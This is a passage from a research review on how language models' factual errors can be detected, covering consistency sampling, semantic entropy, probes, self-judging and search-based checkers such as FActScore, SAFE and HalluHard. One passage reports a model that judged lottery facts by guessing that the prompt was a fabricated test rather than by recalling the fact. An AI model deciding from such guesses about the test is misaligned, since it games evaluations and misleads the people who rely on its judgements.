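Later results were mixed. In 2025, Song and colleagues found no gap for the model Qwen-2 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found that models can hold more factual knowledge than either their answers or P(True) reveal.

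The researchers put about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or who a person's spouse is, to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and measured how often different scoring methods ranked a right answer above a wrong one. One method was a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity and had been trained on answers to other questions, labelled right or wrong. In all three models, it ranked answers better than any method based on output probabilities, including P(True). Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

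In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had added the right answer to the list themselves. So recognition can go well beyond recall, though it took a separately trained classifier to show this. The practical gain was also limited. Choosing the answer with the highest internal score improved accuracy by a relative 12% over the model's single most probable answer. A further 40% improvement was out of reach because the right answer never appeared among the samples.

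### Recognition comes before recall

To find out why the gap appears in some studies and not in others, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, so that they would know exactly how often a model had seen each one. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. There were 25 facts in each of six areas, such as politics and medicine, and ten differently worded sentences for each fact. The researchers used a small model (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of four open families: Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Meta's Llama 3.2.

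The models trained only on the sentences, not on the test questions. Some questions asked for the answer ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?"). Others proposed a right or wrong answer for the model to judge. Because models tend to agree with whatever a user suggests, the researchers asked both whether the proposed answer was correct and whether it was incorrect. They tracked the models' ability to answer and to judge answers through three phases of training.

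In every family and at both sizes, the models learned to judge the facts before they could produce them. For a while, a model could judge a fact much better than chance but almost never state it when asked. This gap between judging and producing narrowed as training continued, usually faster in the larger models, although Phi-4 Mini never closed it. Developers who watch only the training loss, the penalty for badly predicted text, would not notice the gap, because the loss can fall steadily while the gap opens and closes.

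The researchers next trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, starting either as soon as a model had learned the invented facts or after 3, 6 or 12 further passes through them. The ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off at a much higher level. Larger models and those trained on the facts for longer retained more of this ability to judge.

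In the last phase, the researchers rewrote every training sentence to give a new answer, as if a different drug now cured the disease. The models switched to the new answer when asked for the cure, but when asked to judge the old and new answers, they accepted both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. It likely arises because the new sentences give the new answer without any statement that the old one has become false. Real updates often leave this out too, since an article about a new benefit rate need not mention the old one. A checker in this state would pass some of the outdated answers that Full Fact found chatbots giving.

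The order of events is convincing because it recurs in all eight models, but the size of the gap is harder to interpret. One of the wrong pairings that models had to reject, given as an example in the appendix, is Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria. A model that already knows how doctors treat malaria can reject this without having learned anything about Hoibalbali. Choosing between two invented drugs for the same invented disease would be a harder test. The models also learned the facts from short, clean sentences after pretraining, whereas a chatbot learns most of what it knows from messier text during pretraining.

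### Index levels, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Nobody outside the companies can control what a commercial model sees in training. Davidson and colleagues therefore chose real facts that the web covers to different degrees and tested Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 families, which were among the leading models in early 2026. The facts covered the years 2002 to 2024:

- closing levels of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' share prices, which the press reports widely
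- final scores of NBA basketball games, which get a medium amount of coverage
- winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, which few people write about after the draw

The researchers made the wrong answers by slightly changing the right ones. They changed index levels by up to 2% and basketball scores by 1 to 10 points, and they replaced two of the five main lottery numbers.

The results fall into three regimes. With very little coverage, models can neither produce a fact nor judge whether it is correct. With more coverage, they can judge it much better than they can produce it, and with plenty of coverage they do both well. Older events tend to fall into the first two regimes and recent ones into the third. The index reaches the third regime earliest and basketball later, while the lottery numbers never fully reach it.

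This pattern may also explain why Song and colleagues found no gap on Natural Questions. If the web covers the answers well enough, a model may have reached the third regime, where the gap has closed. That is plausible, but nobody has counted how often those answers appear in Qwen-2's training data.

The three subjects also differ in more than coverage. Index levels change gradually, so a model that remembers roughly where the market stood that month can reject some wrong values without remembering that day's figure. One lottery draw, however, gives no information about the next. Comparing years within a subject therefore gives better evidence than comparing subjects.

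The table gives averages over the three subjects, with the models set to a low level of reasoning. A model that decided by coin flip would have 50% in both of the last two columns.

| Model | Produces the right answer | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 22% | 44% |
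| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 18% | 36% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 29% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 51% | 71% |

Measuring the gap between judging and producing answers by simple subtraction can be misleading. The smallest GPT model gets 39% of the judgements right, averaged over right and wrong proposals, and produces none of the answers. Its gap of 39 points is the widest of the six, though random guessing would get 50% of the judgements right. Davidson and colleagues define a corrected measure that subtracts what a judge could score by always giving the more common verdict. That score is 50% if half the proposals are wrong, and 90% if only a tenth are. But they use the uncorrected figures when they compare model sizes and find that the gap widens as models shrink. A safer conclusion is that small models are worse at both tasks and particularly bad at rejecting wrong answers.

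Raising the reasoning setting from low to medium did not help much. Recall stayed almost unchanged in every model, and the GPT models became more likely to accept whatever they were shown. GPT 5.4 mini's false acceptance rate rose from 46% to 57%, while its false rejection rate fell from 29% to 9%. The smallest Gemini model, by contrast, became less likely to accept what it was shown.

GPT 5.4 nano refused most requests to produce the less widely covered facts, which was sensible given its poor recall, but no model refused any request to judge a fact. Some of those judgements had little to do with the fact in question and relied instead on guesses about how the test was built. In one response about lottery numbers, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that statements in prompts like the one it was given usually match the real record. In another, it thought it "highly likely that these specific numbers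 are a fabricated test".

The researchers also looked for the multi-verse state in these models, using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in the United States. They asked the models whether a song held a particular position in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in a nearby week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten, and they did worst when the two weeks were adjacent. This fits the idea that the models retain superseded facts. But they may instead have learned which songs held the position without learning the exact dates.

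### Where a checker can help

GPT 5.4 gave the right score for 50% of basketball games from around 2013. When asked to judge proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. At those rates, if it checked 100 answers of which 50 were right, it would accept 40 right answers and 6 wrong ones. About 13% of the accepted answers would be wrong, down from 50% before checking, which is a large improvement given that the model itself gets only half of the scores right.

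The same procedure barely helps with a question about an obscure lottery draw. A checker that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, say half of each, discards half the answers without changing the proportion of errors in the rest.

At the other extreme, if a generator is right 95 times in 100, a checker with the same rates as for the basketball games would catch about 4 of the 5 errors but reject 19 right answers. The checker should do better than that here, because the web covers such facts well, but it would still have few errors to find. So a checker that relies on its own memory helps most with facts that the web covers moderately well.

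The basketball figures probably overstate how well models can detect real hallucinations. The researchers created the wrong scores by changing the right ones at random, whereas a model that writes a wrong score itself has found that score likely enough to write, and may well find it likely again when asked to judge it. Gekhman and colleagues' evidence is more relevant because they used answers that the models had produced themselves, but their best results came from the internal classifier, which users of commercial chatbots can't install.

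### Learning from true statements alone

There is also a mathematical argument that a checker cannot, in general, learn to detect errors from correct text alone. In this argument, the checker receives an endless series of true statements in which every true statement eventually appears. It has a list of possible sets of true statements, one of which is the real set, and it can find out whether the generator could produce any particular statement. After each example, it judges whether the generator can produce a false statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, its judgment is always correct.

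Suppose the truths are the multiples of an unknown number, and the checker is given 12, 30 and 18 as true examples. These fit "multiples of 6", but they also fit "multiples of 3" and "multiples of 1", which covers every whole number. No further true example can contradict "multiples of 1". So a checker that rejects a generator only when a true example contradicts it will never catch one that produces falsehoods as well as all the truths.

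In this case the checker can solve the problem by choosing the narrowest option that fits the examples. The largest number that divides all the examples so far eventually reaches 6 and stays there, at the latest when 6 itself appears, and the checker can then reject a generator that writes 9.

For other lists of possible truths, no such strategy works. Suppose the truths are either all the even numbers or only those up to some unknown limit, and the generator can produce every even number. If the examples are only 2, 4 and 6, repeated over and over, the checker must eventually report that the generator can produce errors, because 6 may be the limit. Once it does, 8 joins the series and the four numbers repeat until the checker reports errors again, then 10 joins, and so on. Every even number eventually appears, so the generator produces no errors, yet the checker reports them infinitely many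 times and never settles on the correct verdict.

In general, true examples are enough to check a generator only when they are also enough to identify the full set of truths. In 1980 the mathematician Dana Angluin worked out exactly when this is possible: each candidate set of truths must contain a finite group of examples that no narrower candidate also contains. For the multiples of 6, the number 6 alone is enough. No finite group is enough for the set of all even numbers if the candidates also include the even numbers up to each limit, because one of those narrower sets will always contain the whole group.

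Labelled falsehoods change the result. If the series contains every statement, marked true or false, the checker can pass the generator until a statement appears that is marked false and that the generator could produce. If the generator makes errors, such a statement must eventually appear. This works for any countable list of possible truths. The underlying contrast dates from 1967, when E. Mark Gold showed that a learner with fully labelled examples can identify the right set from any countable list, while true examples alone are not enough even for some simple lists, as recounted in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

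Such theorems concern what a checker can do "in the limit", which leaves out most of what a user would want to know. The checker may need a billion examples or far more, it may be wrong any number of times before it settles, and it cannot tell when it has settled. Its verdict also applies to the generator as a whole, whereas a chatbot user already knows that the chatbot sometimes errs and wants to know whether a particular answer is true. The positive result is also less impressive than it sounds, because it assumes that somebody will eventually label every possible statement correctly.

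Real text breaks these assumptions because it contains unmarked falsehoods. Li and colleagues give an example in which every statement is true except one, and the learner has to find the exception. If the supposedly true examples may include a single mistake, a list of all the statements is consistent with any one of them being false, so the learner can never find the false one. The learner could find it from pairs of statements in which exactly one is true. Every correct pair must contain the false statement, so the learner can identify it even if a finite number of the pairs are wrong. Such pairs are useless when the truths are either one set of statements or an entirely different set, because pairs that take one statement from each set fit both possibilities.

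Language models may still work as checkers, because their training text includes corrections, fact-checks and marked examination papers, and developers can add more labelled errors. The theorem is a reason not to train a checker on correct text alone, and the experiments on small models illustrate the problem. The models that learned a new cure for Blue Striped Axzazari were trained only on sentences that were true after the change, and they continued to accept the old cure. The classifier that used models' internal activity was trained on examples that included wrong answers labelled as wrong, and it outperformed every method that relied on the models' own output.

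## Checking a model's answer without outside evidence

A user who cannot look an answer up can still examine how the model produced it. The answer may be wrong if the model answers differently when asked again, assigns its answer a low probability, or shows internal activity similar to that seen during earlier errors. These checks need no documents, so they can run on questions that no reference work covers. But they measure instability or uncertainty, which is only indirect evidence that an answer is false.

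### Comparing repeated answers

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checks long passages by relying on the tendency of a model's guesses to vary from one attempt to the next. The model writes a passage, then writes 20 more from the same prompt, with random sampling. In the most accurate version, a language model answers whether each new passage supports each sentence of the original. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's score. For example, if a sentence says that somebody studied in Leeds, and the answers are "Yes" for 3 passages and "No" for the other 17, the sentence scores 17/20, or 0.85.

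The researchers tested this on 238 Wikipedia-style articles written by GPT-3. They labelled the 1,908 sentences by hand and found errors in 73%. The method scored 93.4 out of 100 on a measure that averages, over all thresholds, the share of flagged sentences that are wrong. Random flagging would score 73.0, and GPT-3's token probabilities scored 87.5 at best. A harder task was to find completely invented sentences in articles that also contained some truth. The method scored 53.2 on this, against 29.7 for random flagging. Its score rose to 65.3 when it compared the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real article instead of the model's own samples.

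The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA uses the same idea with only two answers.

### Semantic entropy

Two answers can differ in wording but agree in meaning, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measure how much the meaning varies. Their method has three steps:

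1. The model answers the question ten times, with random sampling.
2. A language model sorts the answers into clusters by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question.
3. A program calculates how widely the answers spread over the clusters:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that an answer falls in cluster c, and the sum runs over all clusters. To estimate p(c), the program adds up the model's probabilities for the sampled answers in each cluster and rescales the totals to sum to 1. If those probabilities are unavailable, the share of the ten answers in each cluster works about as well.

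Suppose a model gives a composer's birth year as 1874 five times, 1878 three times and 1881 twice. The clusters have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so

SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03

The entropy is in nats because it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten different years would give an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. If the model answers "1878" all ten times, there is one cluster with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, even if the composer was born in 1874.

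The score also applies to the question, not to any one answer. It is 1.03 whether the user sees 1874 or 1878, so a checker that flags everything above 0.9 will flag the right year along with the wrong ones.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models from 2023 and five sets of questions. The method's average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the clustering step and 0.698 for P(True), the probability a model gives to its answer being true. Some failures came from the clustering. When the model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put these in separate clusters and counted the difference as uncertainty.

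Longer texts need more preparation, because two biographies of the same person may cover different events. The researchers had a program split each biography into single claims and write questions that each claim would answer. The model then answered every question three more times. On 150 claims about 21 people, this method detected errors better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

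### Asking the model how sure it is

Kadavath and colleagues, who introduced P(True), noticed that models tend to rate their own answers as plausible. A plain yes-or-no question works much less well than P(True), at least with small models. In *Grad Detect*, Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) asked eleven open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters whether their own answers were correct. The models answered yes about 78% of the time, whether they were right or wrong, and the AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.57.

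Chatbots can also state their confidence as a percentage. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models from 2025 or earlier, which were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions. In one task, the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, given only the person's sex and an age they had reached. They put their chance of success at 34.2%, but it was 9.6%. On some easy question sets, they were underconfident.

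An average gap of this kind is a smaller problem for a checker than it seems, because the user can require a higher stated confidence before accepting an answer. The checker mainly needs the model to report lower confidence for wrong answers than for right ones, so the check fails if the model reports near-certainty for everything. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model that had to pick a number wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of the cases that called for doubt, compared with 14% when it used words.

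Newer models still make confident errors. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports on models from six developers, including Claude Fable 5, answering questions with hard-to-find evidence. Under the original scoring, 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%) came with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. A provisional regrading, which counted fewer answers as wrong, lowered that share to about 50%.

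Some of the overconfidence comes from the layout of the conversation. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models the same answers either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The models were more confident in answers presented as their own, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for ratings in words. The researchers presented every option of each multiple-choice question both ways, including options the model would not have chosen, so the layout alone was enough to raise confidence.

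A user can avoid this effect by pasting the answer into a message as if somebody else had written it, which brings the model's confidence closer to its accuracy. But the effect raises confidence in right and wrong answers alike, so avoiding it may do little to help tell them apart.

Training may help more. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for justified confidence and penalised confident errors. The model then assigned much lower confidence to its wrong answers, without losing accuracy.

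### Reading internal activity

Gekhman and colleagues used a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to find knowledge that a model did not express in its answers. To build a probe, a developer asks the model questions with known answers, labels each response right or wrong, and records the activity at one layer of the network as the model processes the end of the response. The classifier learns which patterns accompany errors and can then score new answers.

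Probes need labelled errors to train on, and they may learn features of the training questions that don't help predict errors on other questions. The probes that Farquhar and colleagues used for comparison became less accurate on questions from a different dataset.

Kamat and colleagues instead examine how each parameter would have to change to make the model more likely to begin its reply with a fixed word such as "Sure". They compare this pattern, called a gradient, with the average pattern for questions the model had answered correctly and the average for those it had answered incorrectly. On trivia questions, their method reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86, compared with 0.74 to 0.81 for semantic entropy and 0.69 to 0.77 for a probe. Like a probe, it requires access to the model's parameters.

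### Errors that a model repeats

Repeated sampling cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common such errors are and how well other methods catch them. For each question, they took the model's most probable answer and 15 random samples. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning as that answer.

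In nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples were much rarer in the larger models, while self-consistent errors, which recur across samples, were about as frequent or slightly more so. Larger models therefore make fewer errors, but repeated sampling will miss a greater share of them.

The table shows the AUROC for both kinds of error, averaged over four models and two question sets from the published figures.

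| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

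Semantic entropy's failure follows almost directly from the definition. An answer that stays the same in 15 samples will nearly always have zero entropy in ten, while some right answers vary a little and so look more suspect. The method can therefore do worse than guessing. The other methods also get worse, which is more informative because the definition doesn't require it. Even a probe is less able to distinguish these errors from right answers.

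Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions copied from training data may cause many self-consistent errors, but they did not test this.

The problem also appears in a more recent commercial model. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.62 on GPT-5.4, depending on the dataset. Across the models they tested, all the samples fell into one cluster for 39% to 99% of the questions answered wrongly.

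Some of those samples probably did differ, however, and the clustering apparently hid useful disagreement. The researchers clustered samples using a numerical measure of text similarity and a cut-off, which could put two financial summaries together even if they named different companies. On the dataset of such summaries, the source of the 99% figure, a score that used the same similarities without a cut-off had an AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.49 for semantic entropy.

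A score based on token probabilities did better than semantic entropy on all seven datasets for GPT-5.4, but it can also miss errors that a model makes confidently. Depending on the dataset, the models gave 21% to 56% of the single-cluster errors, where all the sampled answers had the same wrong meaning, with more certainty than a typical right answer.

### Adding a second model

Different models often repeat different errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. On the rest, Llama might still make the same error some of the time, or accept it when shown it.

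Tan and colleagues used this difference to improve their probes. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe reads the second model's activity. The final score combines the two:

score = (1 − λ) × first probe + λ × second probe

The researchers chose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, on separate validation data. The second probe raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83 when the probes came from a different question set, and from 0.81 to 0.86 when they came from the same one.

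Both the size and the family of the second model mattered. For science questions answered by Qwen2.5-7B, the original probe scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a small Qwen model raised this to 0.836, and a small Llama model raised it to 0.845. The largest models raised it to 0.869 for Qwen and 0.879 for Llama. The best weight for the large Qwen model was 1, so the final score did not use the activity of the model that wrote the answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from using a more capable model rather than from combining signals from two models.

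### Which errors each method catches

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) divides errors into four kinds and argues that each needs a different check.

| Kind of error | What happens | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model has not learned the fact and guesses | Repeated sampling or a probe |
| Wrong knowledge | The model has learned a falsehood and may repeat it | Outside evidence |
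| Distraction | The model has the fact, but something in the question leads it to another answer | Removing words from the question |
| Unstable reasoning | The model gets the problem right on some attempts and wrong on others | Repeated sampling or a probe |

Hu and colleagues found a failure of distraction with Einstein and Fermi. In a similar example from Tong and colleagues, a model is asked whether a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. and did not play with the All-Stars is Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. It picks Clapton, who did play with them. If the record label is removed from the question, the remaining clue should lead the model to Stewart. By contrast, when a model has answered correctly, removing an important clue tends to leave it undecided. Tong and colleagues trained a classifier on these reactions.

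In a test with Llama 3.1 8B on questions about scientists for which the model had the necessary facts, more than half of the errors were distractions. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.52 for semantic entropy. On school mathematics problems, where an error can arise at any of several steps, SelfCheckGPT had 0.79 and the classifier 0.75.

Errors and methods match less neatly than the table suggests. Semantic entropy scored only 0.50 on the mathematics problems, although it also relies on repeated sampling. The classifier scored 0.95 on trivia questions, its best result, even though distraction explained only 11% of the errors there and wrong knowledge explained 48%. The classifier was also trained on labelled answers, which SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy do not use. The researchers used known answers to sort the errors afterwards, so a user with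 a new answer does not know which check it needs.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) separate errors by whether rephrasing the question can correct them. They asked each question in up to 30 wordings, with different instructions and sampling settings, and found that about ten wordings were enough to sort most errors reliably. They called an error a confabulation if no version produced a right answer. (Farquhar and colleagues use that word for nearly the opposite, errors that change from one sample to the next.) The model's internal activity was more informative about these persistent errors than its output.

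Kim and colleagues also separated confident errors from responses in which the model admitted doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1878". The detection methods flagged the doubtful responses more often than the confident errors. A method can therefore score well on a benchmark by flagging answers that already express doubt, while missing many of the wrong answers that a reader would believe.

Semantic entropy can also be high when a model makes no error. A model asked to name a composer born in 1874 might answer Holst, Schoenberg and Ives on different attempts, and all three answers are correct.

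### What the checks cost

According to Kamat and colleagues, semantic entropy with ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as a single answer. Their own method takes 1.5 to 2 times as much, and a probe adds almost no computation once trained.

SelfCheckGPT can require far more computation. Its most accurate version checks an article by generating 20 extra articles and comparing each sentence with each of them, which took about 160 comparisons for the eight-sentence articles typical of its test. Most of this computation may be unnecessary, since using 4 extra articles instead of 20 lowered the correlation between its scores and human ratings of whole articles only from 0.78 to 0.76.

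Removing words one at a time also requires many runs of the model, though Tong and colleagues kept nearly all the accuracy by testing only the words that seemed most influential. Like probes, their method needs access to the model's internals. A user of a commercial chatbot can usually only repeat the question or ask how sure the chatbot is, and neither helps much when the model confidently makes the same error every time.

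## Checking claims against outside evidence

Even when a chatbot repeats the same wrong birth year every time, checking an encyclopedia can expose the mistake. Developers have therefore built checkers that look things up. Most follow five steps: split the text into single claims, rewrite each claim so it makes sense on its own, search for evidence, judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and combine the verdicts into a score. A language model usually does everything except run the search engine, and it can make mistakes at any step.

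### One paragraph through all five steps

Suppose a chatbot writes this about an invented composer:

> Clara Venn was born in 1878. She studied in Leipzig. Her opera *The Salt Road* had its first performance in 1909. The second was in 1952.

The first and last sentences are true. But Venn studied in London, and the opera's first performance was in 1906.

Splitting is easy here because each sentence makes one claim, but real sentences often make several. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) counted 4.4 claims per sentence in biographies by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. A single verdict on such a sentence would be wrong about at least one of its claims.

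The checker then rewrites each claim so that it can be understood on its own, since a search for "She studied in Leipzig" is unlikely to find useful evidence. It correctly replaces "She" with "Clara Venn". In the last sentence, however, "the second" means the second performance, and the checker rewrites it as a second opera, which turns a true claim into a false one.

The other error comes at the judging step. For the Leipzig claim, the search returns a concert programme that mentions Venn's years teaching piano in Leipzig. The judge accepts the claim because the programme names the right person and city and refers to music lessons.

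| Stand-alone claim | What the search finds | Verdict | Was the original true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara Venn was born in 1878. | A parish register that gives 1878 | Supported | Yes |
| Clara Venn studied in Leipzig. | A programme that mentions her teaching in Leipzig | Supported | No |
| Clara Venn's opera *The Salt Road* had its first performance in 1909. | A review of the first performance, dated 1906 | Not supported | No |
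| Clara Venn's second opera dates from 1952. | A catalogue that lists only one opera | Not supported | Yes |

The checker gives the paragraph a score of 2 out of 4, or 50%. This score is correct only because two errors cancel out. The checker passed one of the two false claims and flagged one of the two true ones. These errors don't affect a developer who compares chatbots by their average scores, but they could mislead a reader who wants to know where Venn studied.

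### FActScore and SAFE

The five-step procedure became standard with FActScore. Its score for a model is the average, over all the responses in which the model does not abstain, of

supported claims ÷ all claims in the response

A claim counts as "supported" if it is supported by a source the user has chosen to trust. Min and colleagues used the English Wikipedia. The method assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Small claims help with the first assumption because, as *OpenFActScore* (2025) notes, raters do not have to decide whether a claim is "partly supported", which is a subjective judgment.

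Min and colleagues first had freelancers check biographies of 183 people, at about $4 per biography. When two freelancers checked the same text, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searched the web, scored 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

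The researchers then automated the procedure, and for each of the three chatbots their best version came within two percentage points of the human score. These scores are averages, so they can match even when judgments of single claims are wrong. ChatGPT judged single claims more accurately than a small model based on Meta's LLaMA, but the average scores it gave InstructGPT and ChatGPT were further from the human scores. Most of its mistakes were acceptances of unsupported claims, which raised its averages. The small model, combined with a second test, wrongly accepted some claims and wrongly rejected others, and these mistakes largely cancelled out, as in the Venn example.

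FActScore also rewards a model for writing very little, since a biography that consists of one correct claim scores 100%. Google DeepMind's SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, comes with a measure that corrects this. If a response contains S supported and N unsupported claims, and readers want about K supported ones, then

precision = S ÷ (S + N)

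recall = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With K = 100, a response with 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4, which gives an F1 score of 0.53. The one-claim biography scores about 0.02.

SAFE also replaced Wikipedia with Google. According to *HalluLens* (2025), its language model was GPT-3.5 Turbo. For each claim, the model wrote a search query, read the results, and used them to write the next one. After five searches, it decided whether the results supported the claim.

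Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's verdicts with those of FActScore's freelancers on about 16,000 claims, and the two agreed on 72%. They then examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. Since SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much, they described its performance as superhuman. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" here meant only better than a crowd worker, and that a fair test would use expert fact-checkers.

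The comparison has two further weaknesses. The freelancers had instructions to check claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web, so a freelancer who correctly reported that Wikipedia did not support a claim could still be judged wrong if the claim was true. The 100 cases were also all disagreements, so we cannot use them to estimate how often SAFE and the freelancers made the same mistake, and shared mistakes are the errors that matter most in the argument about checkers.

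*FactAlign* (2024) gives a rough idea of how much the choice of source matters. It followed SAFE's procedure but searched Wikipedia instead of Google. Its counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. The developers considered the change harmless. Still, the lower correlation for unsupported claims makes sense, because "not supported" often means only that the checker found nothing in the source it searched.

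### Reading the sources that a model cites

SAFE uses only the snippets that a search engine shows under each link, so it can miss evidence in a table or a footnote. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built a checker that opens the linked pages, including PDFs, and used it for one of the hardest current tests of hallucination.

The test has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question is whether a witness may testify that, the night before an assault, the mechanic accused of it talked about visiting his mother 1,000 miles away. After each of the first two answers, another language model writes a natural follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. The prompts include instructions for the model under test to cite a source for each factual claim.

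For the first three subjects, the checker extracts claims and their citations. It searches in up to five rounds and stops early if it has enough evidence. In each round it typically opens at most two web pages and one PDF, and it passes roughly 1,500 words of the most relevant text to the judge, GPT-5-mini. The judge decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether it fully supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. When the judge cannot decide, a model that can run its own web searches takes over.

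Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the checker instead looks for packages, functions and installation commands that do not exist, and fails the whole answer if it finds one.

The table gives hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search. The models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
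|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search lowered the average rate for both models and halved it for Claude. Two of the eight rates rose by two or three points, GPT's on legal questions and Claude's on programming. With at most 1,500 claims per subject and 600 programming answers, those rises could easily be due to chance.

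A failure rate of 30% can include true claims by Claude, because a claim fails if its citation is wrong or if the source supports only part of it. In one case, the checker rejected a reference because the article ran to page 645 and the citation gave 644. The average also mixes units, counting single claims in three subjects and whole answers in the fourth.

Search was far better at preventing invented references than at ensuring that real ones supported the text. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report separately how often the reference itself failed. Subtracting that rate from the total gives the share of claims whose source was real but did not support them.

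| Model, research questions | Reference missing or wrong | Real source, claim not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| The same, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

The middle column barely changed for GPT-5.2. With search, more of its claims had a real source, and the share of those claims that were unsupported fell from about 66% to 49%. Claude's share fell from 74% to 24%. Fan and colleagues point out that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and most research papers are PDFs. Claude cited encyclopedias more often than GPT, which cited papers more often, so part of Claude's lead may come from citing sources it could read.

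In the three subjects with citations, the hallucination rate rose as conversations got longer. A model's input includes its earlier answers, and between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in first answers to research questions reappeared in later answers. On programming questions the rate fell from turn to turn, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower.

The researchers also asked 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. The models were more likely to decline to answer when an artwork or research paper did not exist than when it was real but little known. Fan and colleagues suspect that the real items had left enough traces in the training data to prompt a guess.

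### How far to trust the verdicts

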